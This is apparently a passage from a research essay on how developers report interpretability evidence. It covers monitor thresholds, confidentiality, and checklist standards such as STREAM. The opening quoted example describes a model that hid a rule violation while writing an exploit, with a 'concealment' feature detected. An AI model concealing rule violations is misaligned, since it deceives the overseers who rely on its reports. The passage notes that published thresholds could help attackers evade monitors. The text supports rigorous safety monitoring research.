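> We examined two transcripts in which the model hid a rule violation. In one, a feature we had labelled "concealment" fired along with 230 other features as the model wrote the exploit. The feature also fires in 3% of ordinary coding transcripts. We have not tested whether it fires more often in cover-ups than in honest clean-up work.

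Such a report takes little extra work and would still alert other developers. Its last sentence also identifies the next study to run.

Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. Transcripts may contain users' private data, an exact threshold could help attackers stay below it, and traffic volume may be commercially sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement. A report that does this loses no marks under STREAM.

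Most items in the minimum table don't need such an arrangement. Four counts from a sample of transcripts reveal nothing about any user. A company can state a threshold as a false positive rate without publishing the activation value, and it can give a base rate from a random sample of stated size without disclosing its total traffic. Companies have the strongest case for keeping the transcripts and the details of the monitor secret, so an outside check is justified for those.

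The last objection is that people can complete a checklist without doing rigorous work. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion in their own standard. They tried to make empty compliance harder by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, not just how the developers made the test. They also had five people use a near-final version of the standard to score two recent reports, then reworded criteria based on the feedback.

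Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work between teams and have had little uptake, so they made every field in an evaluation card optional. That is sensible for a database of benchmark scores, where a partial record is still useful. It would be risky for a claim about a feature, because a developer could leave out the one number that undermines the claim, such as the firing rate in controls.

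Tying the required items to the claim avoids some of this trouble, because a team that can't supply an FPR can still meet the standard by making the weaker claim that its evidence supports. Counts are also harder to fill in thoughtlessly than descriptions such as "we validated the feature on a range of transcripts", because readers can check counts against each other. For example, they can recompute an odds ratio and its interval from the four cells of a two-by-two table, or notice that a reported AUROC is impossible given the TPR and FPR beside it.
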